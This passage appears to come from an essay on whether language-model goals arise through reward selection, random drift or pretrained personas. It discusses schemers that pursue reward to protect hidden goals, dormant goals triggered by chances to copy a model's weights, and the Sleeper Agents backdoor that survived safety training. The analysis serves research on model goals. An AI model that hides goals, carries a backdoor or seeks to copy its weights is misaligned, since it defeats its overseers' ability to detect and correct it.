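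The equation holds whatever causes the change, since drift and optimiser bias alter ω just as reward does. It therefore tracks a trait without explaining why the trait changed. Soubki and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for correct arithmetic and measured how far wrong hints from a user swayed its answers. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes. Soubki and colleagues call traits like this hitchhikers because the reward does not explicitly target them. But in some runs the training hints were correct 90% of the time, so following them could have raised the reward, and training may well have selected for following hints.

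Soubki and colleagues' example from biology is open to the same objection. They describe the tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds, which are about half a metre long, as a correlate of fitness and not a cause. But when an experimenter glued extra lengths of feather onto some males' tails, those males had more success in mating, and this kind of intervention reveals selection for a trait.

A goal can drift only if it affects the training algorithm's updates but not the reward. Suppose a goal affects behaviour only in situations absent from training, such as a chance to copy the model's weights to another computer. If the weights that produce the goal do nothing else, their gradient is zero in every batch, so neither reward nor SGD's noise can change them. The goal would stay much as pretraining left it, apart from the effect of weight decay.

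A goal that changes what the model writes during training can drift, but selection acts on it if it affects reward. If a goal lowers the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the rule d < 1/√t implies that selection would outweigh drift after roughly a million responses. Large training runs would therefore remove most goals that regularly interfere with the task.

Some drift is still possible between these cases. A goal could change the reasons a model writes before an answer without changing the answer. It could also share weights with some harmless variation in training, so that random changes in one also change the other. Mao and colleagues' experiment with nonsense questions shifted scores on real arithmetic, which shows that random changes can spread this way.

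### Ready-made goals

Drift is a poor explanation for a complex goal that arises from scratch. To pursue an outcome, a model has to represent it, recognise opportunities to achieve it, plan, and prioritise it over other goals. If these parts are useless until they work together, nothing preserves the early ones while the others develop.

But pretraining has already taught the model to play many characters with their own goals and plans. Drift would then only have to make one character a little more likely to control the model's behavior.

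*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) suggests how varied the results could be. Zhong trained a Qwen model with two billion weights on questions that were mostly about the model itself, and after each answer asked the model to choose its own reward from 0 to 9. The 60 runs began from the same weights and used the same questions in the same order, but they ended with different characters, including a Party loyalist, one that professed love for the universe and one that called itself the Guardian Angel of China.

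Small random differences between the runs probably decided which character gained the early lead. The runs also used two versions of the question about reward, which may explain some of the variety. But the reward was not fixed, because once a run began to favour a character, the model could give that character's answers higher marks, and training then selected for them. With an outside grader, the characters would have spread this way only if that grader had also given their answers higher marks.

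### Would an idle goal wear away?

Mallen and Shlegeris raise a possible objection to the idea that hidden goals would last through training. A schemer pursues reward in training as a means to its hidden goal. If it always does so, it never uses the machinery that would make it stop pursuing reward. That machinery takes up capacity, so training might remove it and leave an ordinary reward-seeker, which pursues reward for its own sake.

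How quickly training removes an unused goal depends on the mechanism. Weight decay multiplies an unused weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay strength λ of 0.1, which are plausible values for pretraining, 100,000 steps reduce the weight to about 5% of its original size. Reinforcement learning often uses a much lower learning rate. With η = 0.000001 and the same λ, 10,000 steps shrink the weight by only 0.1%. Weight decay could therefore remove an unused goal during pretraining but would barely weaken one during a short final stage of reinforcement learning.

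Training could also overwrite the goal by reusing the weights that encode it for something else. This is more likely if the network has little spare capacity, and less likely if the goal relies on the same knowledge and planning that the model needs for ordinary tasks. If it does, the only idle part may be a small switch that controls when to apply that knowledge and planning.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, provides evidence that dispositions can survive training that doesn't trigger them. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training without the 2024 cue failed to remove this behavior, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Because the researchers trained in the behavior deliberately, the experiment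 bears on whether an unselected goal would survive, not whether one would arise.

### Stories about what a goal is for

Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive story fails, its supporters tell another. The same complaint applies to explanations of a model's goals. If a model does well in training, an adaptationist can attribute this to a desire for reward, a secret long-term plan or a bundle of habits. If it passes up a way to cheat that would have earned more reward, the adaptationist can say that it never discovered it. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that their definition of a motive can describe any behaviour, since one can always posit a desire to do exactly what the model did. They value this breadth because it puts habits and plans into one framework, but it also means that a motive's fit with past behaviour is almost no evidence that the model has it.

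The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended adaptationism in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He compared it to reverse engineering, in which engineers take apart a rival's machine and assume that each part has a purpose. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but it suggests hypotheses to test, and replacing the ones that fail with better ones is normal science. Even biologists who think that a trait is a side effect have to test and reject the likely adaptive hypotheses. Dennett also disputed the claim that the spandrels of St Mark's were a side effect. Builders can support a dome over a square space in other ways, for example with small arches across the corners, so the architects may have chosen smooth triangles to provide surfaces for mosaics.

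Højmark and colleagues' study is a good example of the method Dennett had in mind. They started from the idea that reinforcement learning selects for attention to the grader, derived a prediction that could have failed, and tested it. Their result with Olmo 3 casts some doubt on the idea. An adaptationist could reply that Olmo's training was too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking. That would be a reasonable hypothesis if somebody tested it by varying the length and variety of training. Without such a test, it would be the kind of story Gould and Lewontin objected to.

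Explanations that appeal to chance also need to be tested, because "it drifted" can explain any goal after the fact, as can "the starting model already leaned that way". Researchers can test both claims far more easily than biologists can test claims about past evolution, since they can rerun training from the same weights, change the starting model or rewrite the reward.

### What each view predicts

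The table shows what each view implies if researchers repeat a long training run with different random seeds and test the models' goals in new situations. Neither Turner nor Yudkowsky and Soares stated their views as predictions about seeds, so those rows are inferences from their arguments.

| View | New seeds, same starting model | New starting model, same reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
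| The best-rewarded goal wins | Same goal in nearly all runs | Same goal, given enough training | Goal follows the reward |
| Turner: reward strengthens what the model tries | Similar goals if early behaviour is similar | Goals differ if early behaviour differs | Goals change if different behaviour earns reward |
| Geodesic: the starting mix decides between equals | Same goal unless the motives start nearly level | Winner changes with the mix | Winner changes if the motives no longer earn the same |
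| Yudkowsky and Soares: unpredictable proxies | No clear prediction | Proxies may differ | New proxies, also hard to foresee |
| Drift | Goals vary, with no favoured direction | Goals vary among those pretraining supplied | Still vary if the new reward ignores them too |

Rerunning training with new random seeds is not enough to distinguish the first view from Geodesic's, because a strong early lead also makes every run end the same way. Changing the starting mixture can distinguish them. If a goal still becomes dominant when it starts out rare, the reward probably favours it, but if the dominant goal changes with the mixture, the reward does not determine which goal the model ends up with.

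Yudkowsky and Soares's view is the hardest to test this way, because a proxy could be impossible to predict and still appear in every run, as the taste for sweetness appears in nearly every human population. In a better test, researchers would predict a model's goals from its reward before anyone measured them. Repeated success would count against the claim that these goals are unpredictable, at least for models of that size.
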